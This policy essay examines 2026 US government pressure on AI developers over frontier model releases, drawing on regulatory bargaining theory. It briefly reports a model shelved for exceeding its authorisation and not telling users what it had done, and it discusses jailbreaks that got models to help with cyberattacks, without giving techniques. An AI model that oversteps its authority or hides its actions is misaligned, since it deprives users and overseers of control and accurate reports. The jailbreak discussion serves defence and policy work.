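It is not clear what specific concerns officials had about these models. Reports of the request mention national security in general terms. OpenAI rated Sol's cyber skills below "Critical", the top level in its own rules for dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. Officials may have distrusted OpenAI's rating or wanted time to check it.

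The limit also covered Terra and Luna. OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason, which gives officials some justification for including the smaller two. Without that result, there would seem to be little to gain from holding back Terra, which OpenAI describes as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, a model that was already public.

### Thirteen days

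OpenAI planned to add more companies in the second week and open the models to everyone soon after. The company said officials supported that schedule as long as further testing turned up nothing concerning. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the models went public the next day. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

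The release was "cleared" in practice, but the June order rules out mandatory preclearance, so OpenAI could legally have launched without approval. Neither OpenAI nor the government explained what the extra testing had found or why 13 days was enough.

The delay disrupted users less than the Fable halt did. Gartner, a research firm, called the halt the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Businesses that have built their work around Fable have to find a replacement overnight, while those waiting for Sol can keep using GPT-5.5.

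Trump's allies still split over the delay. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, recalled Trump's promise to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios (2026), *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). He blamed the government's alarm on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Civil liberties groups had a different objection. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Combs (2026), for *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, that a few people would soon control a powerful "expressive technology" without democratic accountability.

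### Who chooses the first customers?

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen its partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar programme for security specialists. One source said that future partner lists would need explicit government approval. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws launched that week, would put the White House in charge of deciding who got access.

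A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is legally correct but hard to accept as a description of practice. Seventeen days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Officials had also been emailing developers the names of cleared partners since 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. Perhaps the clearances were only advice and a developer could have added a customer that officials rejected, but no developer is reported to have tried.

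Later evidence gives less support to CNBC's claim about Gold Eagle. The June order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating scans and patches, and there is no public evidence that it has chosen any company's customers. CNBC also suggested that company-run programmes might not survive, but Google launched a new one in September and OpenAI was working to expand Daybreak in November. Officials may still check the names of participants in those programmes.

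### What the list decides

A place on the list is worth money. If one of two rival security firms gets Sol and the other does not, the first can sell its findings for two weeks while the second waits. Two weeks is a small advantage, but the order does not limit how long the partner stage can last. OpenAI did not disclose which companies had early access, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*, and officials have not published how they choose. A company left off the list therefore cannot find out why or appeal the decision. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". This process favours firms with contacts in Washington, even if no official intends it to.

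The list also determines which defenders can start work first. OpenAI wrote that Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. If that is right, a short list hinders defenders more than attackers. Officials can fairly reply that this is the seller's opinion, and that each extra partner adds an account that someone could steal or share.

A short list protects people less the sooner an equivalent model appears elsewhere. On the day of CNBC's report, eight days after GPT-5.6 went public, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC wrote that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. In April, Anthropic's Jack Clark had guessed that Chinese open models would need a year or more to match his company's newest model. General benchmarks do not measure hacking skill, so the American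 lead there may be longer, but a partner stage of several months would still use up much of it.

### Foreign companies and allied governments

The best argument for letting officials check the list is the case of a South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos that officials suspected of ties to China. A developer can check that a customer exists and pays its bills, but intelligence agencies may know things about its owners that the developer cannot find out. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off when asked. If so, officials were able to have one doubtful customer removed without affecting the others.

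Commerce's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected far more than doubtful customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that they also shut out foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. When Mythos 5 came back, the institutions on Commerce's list were all American. Two days after Commerce lifted the controls completely, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models and now valued partners for how they could help America win the AI race.

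European officials had complained that their access depended on decisions in Washington, and it still does now that Commerce has lifted the controls. A European bank that builds its defences on an American model still cannot know whether or when it will get the next version. Asked whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, an American effort to build a coalition of allies on AI, a State Department representative told Combs that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". That may be so, but both are American goals, and the answer does not explain what the allies get in return.

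Allies can turn to Chinese models, which Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called an attractive back-up for some uses, especially when they are open. Analysts at RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, warned that the restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. But Leicht told Axios that no other country is close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. Allies therefore have little leverage, at least in the short run.

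The restrictions also affect foreign governments' testers. American officials have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let them test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find jailbreaks. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The request would therefore make the better-funded tester wait, which makes sense for secrecy but probably not for finding flaws before launch.

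### Releases from August to December

After the White House finished its framework in early August, the public learned about reviews mostly from the companies. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which developers were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The testing centre had stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

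| Model | Who got it first | Reason for any limit | Known government role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 series, 26 June | About 20 partners; the public on 9 July | Government request | Officials approved partners and reportedly gave a green light |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected customers, then a wider group | OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features | OpenAI submitted it for review |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Vetted cyber defenders | Google wanted to improve safeguards first | Google took part in the voluntary process |
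| GPT-6.1 Astra, held back in September | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | OpenAI disliked how it behaved | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November | Paying subscribers and developers | Extra filters on cyber requests | None reported |

Altman has said OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. The emails clearing trusted partners run until 17 September, so some may concern Astra, though they could concern another developer's model. There is no clear evidence that officials asked OpenAI to delay Astra. The limits on its cyber features look like OpenAI's own decision, since the company had rated Astra "Critical", a level Sol stayed below.

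Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind programme, in which Google vets organisations and restricts access to approved teams (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). These members get a version without the usual guardrails, according to the title of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google also took part in the government's voluntary process for early access. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", and Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards (BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). This wording suggests that Google chose the limit itself, but OpenAI's June announcement used similar language in its section on safeguards,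 and officials had asked for that limit.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Under the June order, the government reviews how well a model can hack. A model that exceeds its instructions while building a spreadsheet might easily pass that review, so OpenAI was probably dealing with a problem that the government's benchmark does not measure.

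On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller GPT-6.2 Sol straight to paying subscribers and developers. It rated both models "Critical" for cyber, and Astra was its first public model to reach "High" for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company added filters for risky security requests and was working to expand less restricted access for vetted specialists through Daybreak (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026).

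In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit a model to about 20 customers. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which it rated as more dangerous, to anyone with a subscription, and Bloomberg's report mentions no government request. Officials may have reviewed GPT-6.2 quietly and found the filters good enough. They may also have grown more comfortable with OpenAI, or less willing to slow it down while Chinese models caught up. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether OpenAI submitted the model at all.

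Talks continued on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord, a set of voluntary commitments on their internal controls. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines the White House announced cover how companies supervise their own models, and none sets a condition for a release or a partner list.

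### Consent or fear?

OpenAI's briefings look mostly voluntary. They began around the end of May, before Commerce had acted against Anthropic. OpenAI also wanted a say in the framework, and it criticised the arrangement publicly without any visible penalty.

OpenAI accepted the 20-customer limit when Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, and the officials discussing it included Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic. On 15 June, Insurance Journal (2026) had already warned that the order could set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note of how the government had treated Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can be certain how much that influenced its decision, but it very likely had some effect. There are no reports that an official threatened OpenAI, though a threat would have been unnecessary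 after 12 June.

Fear explains less well why developers held models back in the autumn. Google and OpenAI had their own reasons, including the risk of embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 over a fault that officials had apparently not raised. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and release when they called for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

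Both sides benefit from calling these agreements voluntary, because developers look responsible and officials can say they do not run a licensing regime. A better test of whether they are voluntary is what happens to a developer that refuses. The best-documented case is Anthropic's reported refusal on 12 June, which a source close to the company disputes. Lutnick's letter arrived that afternoon. If another developer turned down a request and still launched on schedule, that would be much stronger evidence that companies are free to refuse.

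## Why do officials bargain instead of applying a rule?

In June 2026, officials had no rule to apply to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. They could influence a release by persuading the developer or by using a legal power written for another purpose. They used such a power against Anthropic, which probably made it easier to persuade OpenAI. Legal scholars have studied this kind of bargaining for almost fifty years, mostly in fields unrelated to AI.

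### The shadow of the law

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) examines how the law affects divorces that never reach a contested hearing, probably more than nine in ten American divorces at the time. Mnookin and Kornhauser argue that each spouse has a rough idea of what a judge would order if talks failed, and that this expected order gives each of them "bargaining chips". In one of their examples, the law gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. A father who wants more time then has to offer something for it, perhaps more money, even if the couple never argue before a judge.

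"Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law" lists five influences on a bargain: what each side wants; what a court would impose; how uncertain that outcome is and how each side feels about risk; what a dispute costs and who can afford it; and tactics.

A frontier developer's strongest leverage is that it can legally launch a model without asking anyone, while Commerce's is a letter requiring export licences. The letter's legal basis is doubtful for hosted models, but that matters less than the effect of a dispute, because a developer that contests the letter may lose its best product for as long as the case lasts.

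Anthropic's choices in 2026 fit this account. It sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which judges could review at least in part, but negotiated over the June export controls, where access to judicial review was much more limited. The company had other reasons to settle in June, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Officials also have a reason to avoid court. If a judge ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, Commerce would lose its main threat against every later release. Until a judge rules, developers have to assume the threat may be lawful. There is no evidence that officials reasoned this way, but they lifted the controls before a court decided the customer lawsuit against them.

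Mnookin and Kornhauser also borrow an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling that helps explain staged releases. Two people each want to give $1 million to the Red Cross, but only if the other does too, and neither trusts the other to pay second. If they split the gifts into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. OpenAI's plan to widen access to GPT-5.6 in stages was similar. Each step gave officials some evidence before the next one and let OpenAI see whether officials were keeping to the schedule.

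### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how one halt can change later negotiations. The two durations below come from the GPT-5.6 delay and the Fable halt, and the other numbers are invented.

Officials ask a developer to delay a launch by 13 days. The developer thinks that if it refuses and launches anyway, there is a probability *p* that officials will halt the model for 18 days. A day of unplanned halt costs *m* times as much as a day of planned delay, because customers already depend on the model. Measured in days of planned delay, accepting costs 13 and refusing costs *p* × *m* × 18 on average. The developer therefore accepts if

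13 ≤ *p* × *m* × 18.

If an unplanned day is no worse than a planned one (*m* = 1), the developer accepts only when *p* is above about 0.72. If an unplanned day is three times as bad (*m* = 3), it accepts once *p* is above about 0.24, so a company that thinks officials will probably do nothing may still agree to wait.

The right-hand side of the formula is also the longest delay the developer would accept. Before 12 June 2026, the government had never halted a frontier model, so a developer might have put *p* at 2%. With *m* = 3, it would have accepted a delay of about one day. If the Fable halt raised its estimate to 30%, it would have accepted about 16 days. A developer might therefore agree to a request after the halt that it would have refused before.

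The formula assumes that officials won't halt a model if its developer agrees to wait. If they might still halt it after the delay, with probability *q*, the condition becomes 13 ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *m* × 18. With *p* at 30%, *q* at 10% and *m* = 3, the right-hand side falls to 10.8 and the developer refuses to wait. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and still lost the model three days after it, so *q* may not be small. Officials who want cooperation have to make a halt clearly less likely for companies that cooperate, because arbitrary halts weaken the officials' bargaining position.

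Real developers face a harder problem because they may not know how long a delay will last. Anthropic did not know on 12 June how long the halt would last, because the letter applied until further notice. It lasted 18 days. A delay also hurts a developer more if a rival launches in the same week, and less if the developer wanted more testing anyway.

### A ladder of sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the most influential defence of negotiated regulation in 1992, when they proposed an "enforcement pyramid". A later study, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, describes it as a ladder of sanctions on which officials start with persuasion and use coercion only as a last resort. They move up the ladder if a company will not cooperate and back down when it does.

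This approach is meant for companies whose motives officials cannot see. Firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that punishes first loses the goodwill of firms that wanted to behave well, and spends its budget on lawsuits. Braithwaite watched inspectors in nursing homes, where the same manager could be caring one moment and ruthless the next, and concluded that inspectors should usually appeal to a manager's better side first. They also need penalties to fall back on. According to Braithwaite in *Responsive regulation*, companies cooperate at the base of the pyramid, where officials rely on persuasion, partly because they know that officials can escalate.

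One condition for bargaining to work is that the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, as frontier AI developers and officials do. A company that never expects to deal with the regulator again has little reason to keep its word. But OpenAI launched three new groups of models between June and November 2026, and it will want officials' goodwill for the next one.

American officials, however, had almost no options between a request and a severe sanction. Commerce could ask Anthropic for a fix, but it could not fine a developer for weak safeguards or order a particular repair. On 12 June it went from phone calls to a licence requirement with criminal penalties in one afternoon. When the only sanction is that severe, a company may doubt that officials will use it over a minor problem, and using it may do disproportionate harm. Commerce did de-escalate by lifting the controls, as the theory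 recommends, but it did not publish its reasons.

Braithwaite also wants third parties involved in the pyramid, because he warns that companies will capture and corrupt regulation if it remains a transaction between them and the state. Trump's order told officials to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and, as Just Security points out, mentioned no other group. The article argues that this may suit the largest developers, which have access to the White House and may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from a general law. It also notes that the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

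### Are threats better than rules?

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, goes further than Ayres and Braithwaite and defends threats as a substitute for rules in some industries. He uses "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech, private meeting or similar act in which officials signal that they may take action over a company's conduct. He thinks threats are most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. A formal rule made then may be litigated for years and, even if it is a bad rule, remain in force for years more. If officials do nothing, the public has no influence while the industry takes shape.

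One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to reach the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

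Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of an uncertain industry. Within three months, OpenAI's strongest model had reached the company's top cyber risk level and a Chinese rival had largely caught up on general benchmarks. A detailed rule written around the models of early June would have looked out of date by autumn.

Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, rejected the argument in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014). He called the choice between a premature rule and doing nothing a false dilemma, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it later. In an emergency, the Administrative Procedure Act allows a faster rulemaking. The FCC opened a formal inquiry three years after Powell's speech and could have done so at the start. Brito adds that courts later repeatedly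 found that the FCC lacked authority for this kind of internet regulation, so Madison River had paid to settle a claim the agency might well have lost.

His objection about speed is even stronger for AI exports, because Commerce can often publish a binding export rule without asking for comments first. Section 1758, the power it used in June, is slower, but Commerce could probably have published an interim rule with a stated test for dangerous models within days or weeks. Agreeing on the test would have been harder, and 90-minute deadlines do not help officials do that.

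A threat is also more useful when the whole industry hears it. Powell spoke in public, so every provider learned what the FCC wanted. Officials made their June request to OpenAI in private and kept the August framework secret, so other developers could not find out what would satisfy the officials.

Wu also defends private threats. According to Brito, he thought a warning letter could be especially useful when an agency does not yet know the facts, because it may stop the activity anyway. His example was Federal Trade Commission letters to shops selling "bamboo" clothing that the agency believed was really rayon. Brito answers that the agency does not seem to have had evidence against those shops. Commerce was in a somewhat similar position on 12 June, since nobody has publicly shown that Amazon's method worked on harder targets. But acting on thin evidence is much harder to defend in Anthropic's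 case, because a shop can relabel a shirt at little cost, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw its best product worldwide.

Wu accepts that threats become harder to justify once an industry settles. Frontier AI is still changing, but the government's procedure for reviewing it is partly settled. By December 2026, officials had been reviewing models for six months, and their framework had been in writing for four. Uncertainty about the technology explains why officials might want to revise the framework often, but not why companies cannot read it.

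### Arm-twisting and equal treatment

In 1997, the law professor Lars Noah described a similar practice at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and called it administrative "arm-twisting". In passages quoted by Bexis (2008), a blogger on drug and device law, Noah describes an agency threatening a sanction or withholding a benefit to get "voluntary" compliance with a request that it could not impose directly. For example, the FDA generally had no power to order recalls, so it encouraged companies to recall products themselves. Noah thought this worked, and escaped scrutiny, partly because heavily regulated companies "believe that they cannot afford to resist agency demands".

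AI developers depend less on one regulator than drug companies do, and they resist more openly. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, and OpenAI publicly criticised the limit it had accepted. But Noah's point about scrutiny still applies, because a company that agrees to a request leaves nothing for a judge to review, even if officials had no power to impose it. For example, nobody has identified a law that would have let officials require the 20-customer limit.

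Private bargains can also treat similar companies differently without anyone being able to tell why. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, agreed on a 13-day wait with OpenAI, and made no reported request in November, when OpenAI released models it rated as more dangerous. The models and safeguards differed, so there may be a good reason for each decision. Under a published rule, a rival could at least ask whether officials had applied the same test.

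Peter Schuck, a law professor who had served in the federal health department, defended adversarial procedures on related grounds in *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation* (1979). He argued that they give each participant a strong incentive to produce facts and to dispute the other side's. The calls on 12 June had little of this, and the hospitals, banks and programmers about to lose the model did not take part. Litigation would have been too slow to settle the technical question by that evening, but even a short written exchange would have made each side state its evidence.

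### When does pressure become unlawful?

American courts let officials persuade private companies to suppress speech but not coerce them into it. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it reminded distributors in the letters that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list, and he stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though he was legally free to ignore the letters.

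In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's for unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. In such cases, courts can consider the official's words and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. A regulator may enforce a valid law against a company but may not use it as leverage to punish someone else's speech.

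Most of those signs of coercion were present on 12 June. Officials had power over Anthropic's exports, set a deadline and followed with a legal order the same afternoon. *Vullo* would be a strong precedent for the company if they had been trying to suppress a book.

It is unclear whether *Bantam Books* or *Vullo* applies to the release of a model. Courts have not decided whether releasing one is speech. In both cases, officials allegedly disliked what somebody was saying, whereas in June officials said they were worried about what a product could do. The First Amendment ruling that Anthropic won against the Pentagon concerned punishment for the company's public criticism of the government and would not by itself protect a model's answers.

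OpenAI's case is harder still, since there are no reports of a threat. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, calls the American line between persuasion and coercion "somewhat fictitious" because an official's words always have the power of the state behind them. The calculation above supports his view, since a recent halt gives a polite request much of the force of a threat. But a court that accepted this argument in full would have to treat almost every request from a powerful official as coercion, including a reasonable one to fix a bug. *Bantam Books* suggests a narrower approach, in which a judge looks at what officials did around the request. An export order against a rival two weeks earlier might count as evidence of coercion, but no court has said so.

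These cases also need a willing plaintiff. Álvarez Ugarte observes that they arise only when a company resists or an affected third party goes to court, and that both are rare. A company that has just reached an agreement with officials will seldom want to reopen the dispute. Customers could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by social media users who could not show that federal pressure had caused platforms to remove their posts. OpenAI's customers could more easily show that government pressure affected them, because the company said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request. But the limit lasted only 13 days, so a judge might well have declared their case moot.

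Most of the evidence is also private. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 in the lower court's decision in the *Murthy* litigation, and 67 of them were emails, calls or meetings that outsiders could not see at the time. He proposes that officials and companies keep records of such contacts and disclose them regularly. The government already has such records for AI, including the emails used to clear trusted partners, but it has withheld them all.

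### Foreign investment and vehicle recalls

Officials in two older fields also bargain with companies under the threat of a much harsher measure, but they follow a published procedure.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It often deals with a risk through a binding mitigation agreement, in which the buyer might promise to keep sensitive data in the United States or to let only approved staff into a site. The committee can fine a company that breaks the agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, the president can block the deal.

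This resembles the talks over Fable 5, but the companies know much more about the process. The statute lists the security factors, and published regulations define which deals the committee covers. The first review lasts up to 45 days and an investigation up to 45 more, with a possible 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. Courts cannot review his decision itself, but they have required some disclosure to the companies. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and might have benefited from a similar right.

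Vehicle recalls are closer to a software fix. A carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. Carmakers start nearly all recalls themselves, though some only after the agency has opened an investigation or asked for a recall. In *Product Recalls*, Schwartz and Adler (1984) studied the NHTSA's programme and two others. They described recalls as an effective tool that protects agencies as well as consumers, provided the public takes part promptly.

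These talks involve bargaining. In 2013, the NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million Jeeps over the risk of fuel-tank fires. Chrysler publicly refused, then agreed two weeks later to recall about 1.6 million. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its driver-assistance system, while stating that it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The fix was a software update, and owners could keep driving. Both companies stayed in business during these disputes. If a maker keeps refusing, the NHTSA has to publish an initial decision and hold a public meeting before it issues a final order, which the maker can contest in court.

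| | Published criteria | Time limits | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Security factors in the statute, with detailed regulations | 45 days, then up to 45 more, with a possible 15-day extension; 15 days for the president | The president can block or undo the deal |
| Vehicle recalls | A safety defect, or a breach of a published standard | Five working days for the maker to report a defect; no fixed limit on the agency's investigation | Published decision, public meeting, order, then court |
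| Frontier AI under the June order | Secret threshold | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; none for the partner stage | No formal consequence, but Commerce may impose export controls |

Published criteria change what the two sides bargain about. A developer that knows the criteria can use its own test results to estimate the chance of a halt instead of guessing officials' mood. It can also fix weaknesses before launch, when repairs are cheaper. Officials could publish the skills they measure and the consequences of exceeding the limit, while keeping the benchmark questions secret.

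A statutory deadline limits how much a developer gives up by agreeing to wait. The developer can plan around a 13-day delay, but if the pause has no end date, it has to consider the worst case. A deadline also puts pressure on officials, who must either act in time or allow the release. That may lead them to act too early on weak evidence, so CFIUS's longer second stage for difficult cases makes sense.

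Companies and officials can get around a deadline, however. When CFIUS runs short of time, the buyer often withdraws its filing and submits it again, which restarts the review period. The committee's dispute with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, began in 2019 and lasted for years. ByteDance moved American users' data to servers run by the American company Oracle to ease the government's concerns, as Álvarez Ugarte recounts, but Congress still passed a law against the company in April 2024.

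## When do officials halt a whole model instead of narrowing its use?

Officials are most likely to halt a whole model when no narrower measure is ready, or when they do not trust the one the developer offers. Both were true of Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes without preparation, but a narrower measure usually depends on work done months earlier.

### Six measures, from narrow to broad

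| Measure | Who loses what | What somebody must know or build first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed classifier | All users lose the blocked answers and some harmless ones | Examples of the technique; a way to count false alarms |
| Checks on users | Unverified users lose the risky skill | Identity records; criteria for a trustworthy user |
| Removal of one capability | Everybody loses that skill | A way to separate it from the rest of the model |
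| Staged access | Everybody outside the first group waits | A list of partners; a test for widening it |
| Limits by country | People in the excluded countries lose the model | Reliable location data; help from cloud partners |
| Full withdrawal | Everybody loses the model | Control of the servers |

Anthropic knowingly sets its classifiers to block some harmless security requests, and it can widen this "safety margin" quickly because it does not first have to work out exactly how a jailbreak functions. Training a classifier to recognise a particular technique takes longer, and in Fable's case it took until the end of June.

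Officials can more easily ask a developer to block more uses of a model if both sides have names for those uses. In early July, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use is work that both professionals and criminals do, such as breaking into a network or turning a flaw into a working attack. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Fable's classifiers are meant to stop the first two categories and a large part of the third. If officials had had this list in June, they could have asked Anthropic to block a particular category for a week, but the company published it only after the halt had ended.

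Vetting users would let professionals keep access to high-risk skills. Anthropic expects to block these skills in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors". By May 2025, it was vetting some users by hand to exempt them from certain classifiers. It checked whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. Manual vetting can work for a few hundred organisations, but Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In October, four months too late for Fable, Anthropic expanded a three-tier verification programme that fills part of this gap.

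Removing a model's ability to find software flaws also leaves it bad at repairing them. A developer could instead limit how people use that ability, for example by letting the model answer questions but not run programs by itself over many steps, but this would also stop much of the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

Staged access works best before launch. Once a model is public, restricting it to a short list of partners cuts off nearly everyone, which for most customers is the same as a halt. Limits by country are easier to add after launch, but users can disguise their location and domestic criminals keep access.

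*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, proposes a similar range of responses, from patching the jailbreak, through identity checks and wider repairs to the safeguards, to cutting off public access. CNAS adds that the government can help likely targets strengthen their defences, which does not restrict the model.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

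Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt costs a model's users and developer 100 a day and prevents all the harm the model would do. If officials have no other tool, a halt makes sense once they expect that harm to exceed 100 a day.

Now suppose the developer has a stricter classifier that costs 10 a day in blocked work and removes 90% of the harm. If the expected harm is *h* a day, using the classifier costs 10 + 0.1*h* in total. A halt is then cheaper only if

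10 + 0.1*h* > 100, which means *h* > 900.

If the expected harm is between 100 and 900 a day, officials should use the classifier if they have it and halt the model if they don't, even though the danger is the same. At 300 a day, the classifier saves 60 a day compared with a halt, or 1,080 over 18 days, so it would have been worth spending a good deal to have one ready.

The result also depends on whether officials believe the 90% figure. If they think there is a 50% chance that the classifier does nothing, they expect it to leave 55% of the harm, and the threshold for a halt falls from 900 to about 164. A tester whom both sides trust may therefore be almost as valuable as the classifier.

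Customers and the developer bear most of the 100, but officials would get much of the blame for an attack. Officials may therefore halt a model at lower levels of harm than is justified by this calculation.

### Why nothing narrower was ready in June

Officials learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that Commerce acted on another company's tip before the testing process in Trump's June order could have started. A tip can show that a method worked once, but to choose a narrow measure, officials also need to know whether it works on harder targets and whether other models give the same help without a jailbreak. Anthropic eventually ran the comparison with other models itself and published the results on the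 day the controls ended.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on models across the industry, judge its severity and decide what to make public. Independent researchers could then report their findings to the government too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks even to developers. If only companies can reach the Treasury Secretary, what officials know about jailbreaks depends on which companies report them.

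The two sides also had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. One existing scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives a score out of ten based on how many companies' models a technique works on, how many subjects it can be adapted to and how faithful the answers are. It does not measure whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, which was Anthropic's main argument. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, reports that every member had published a framework covering advanced cyber threats. Developers' own thresholds determine when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not what to do when a safeguard fails.

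Severity alone does not explain which models officials halt. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. By August, researchers had found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers. A universal jailbreak is more serious than the narrow one Anthropic described, yet there are no reports that officials halted either OpenAI model. OpenAI may have fixed the problems quickly, or officials may have found the company easier to deal with.

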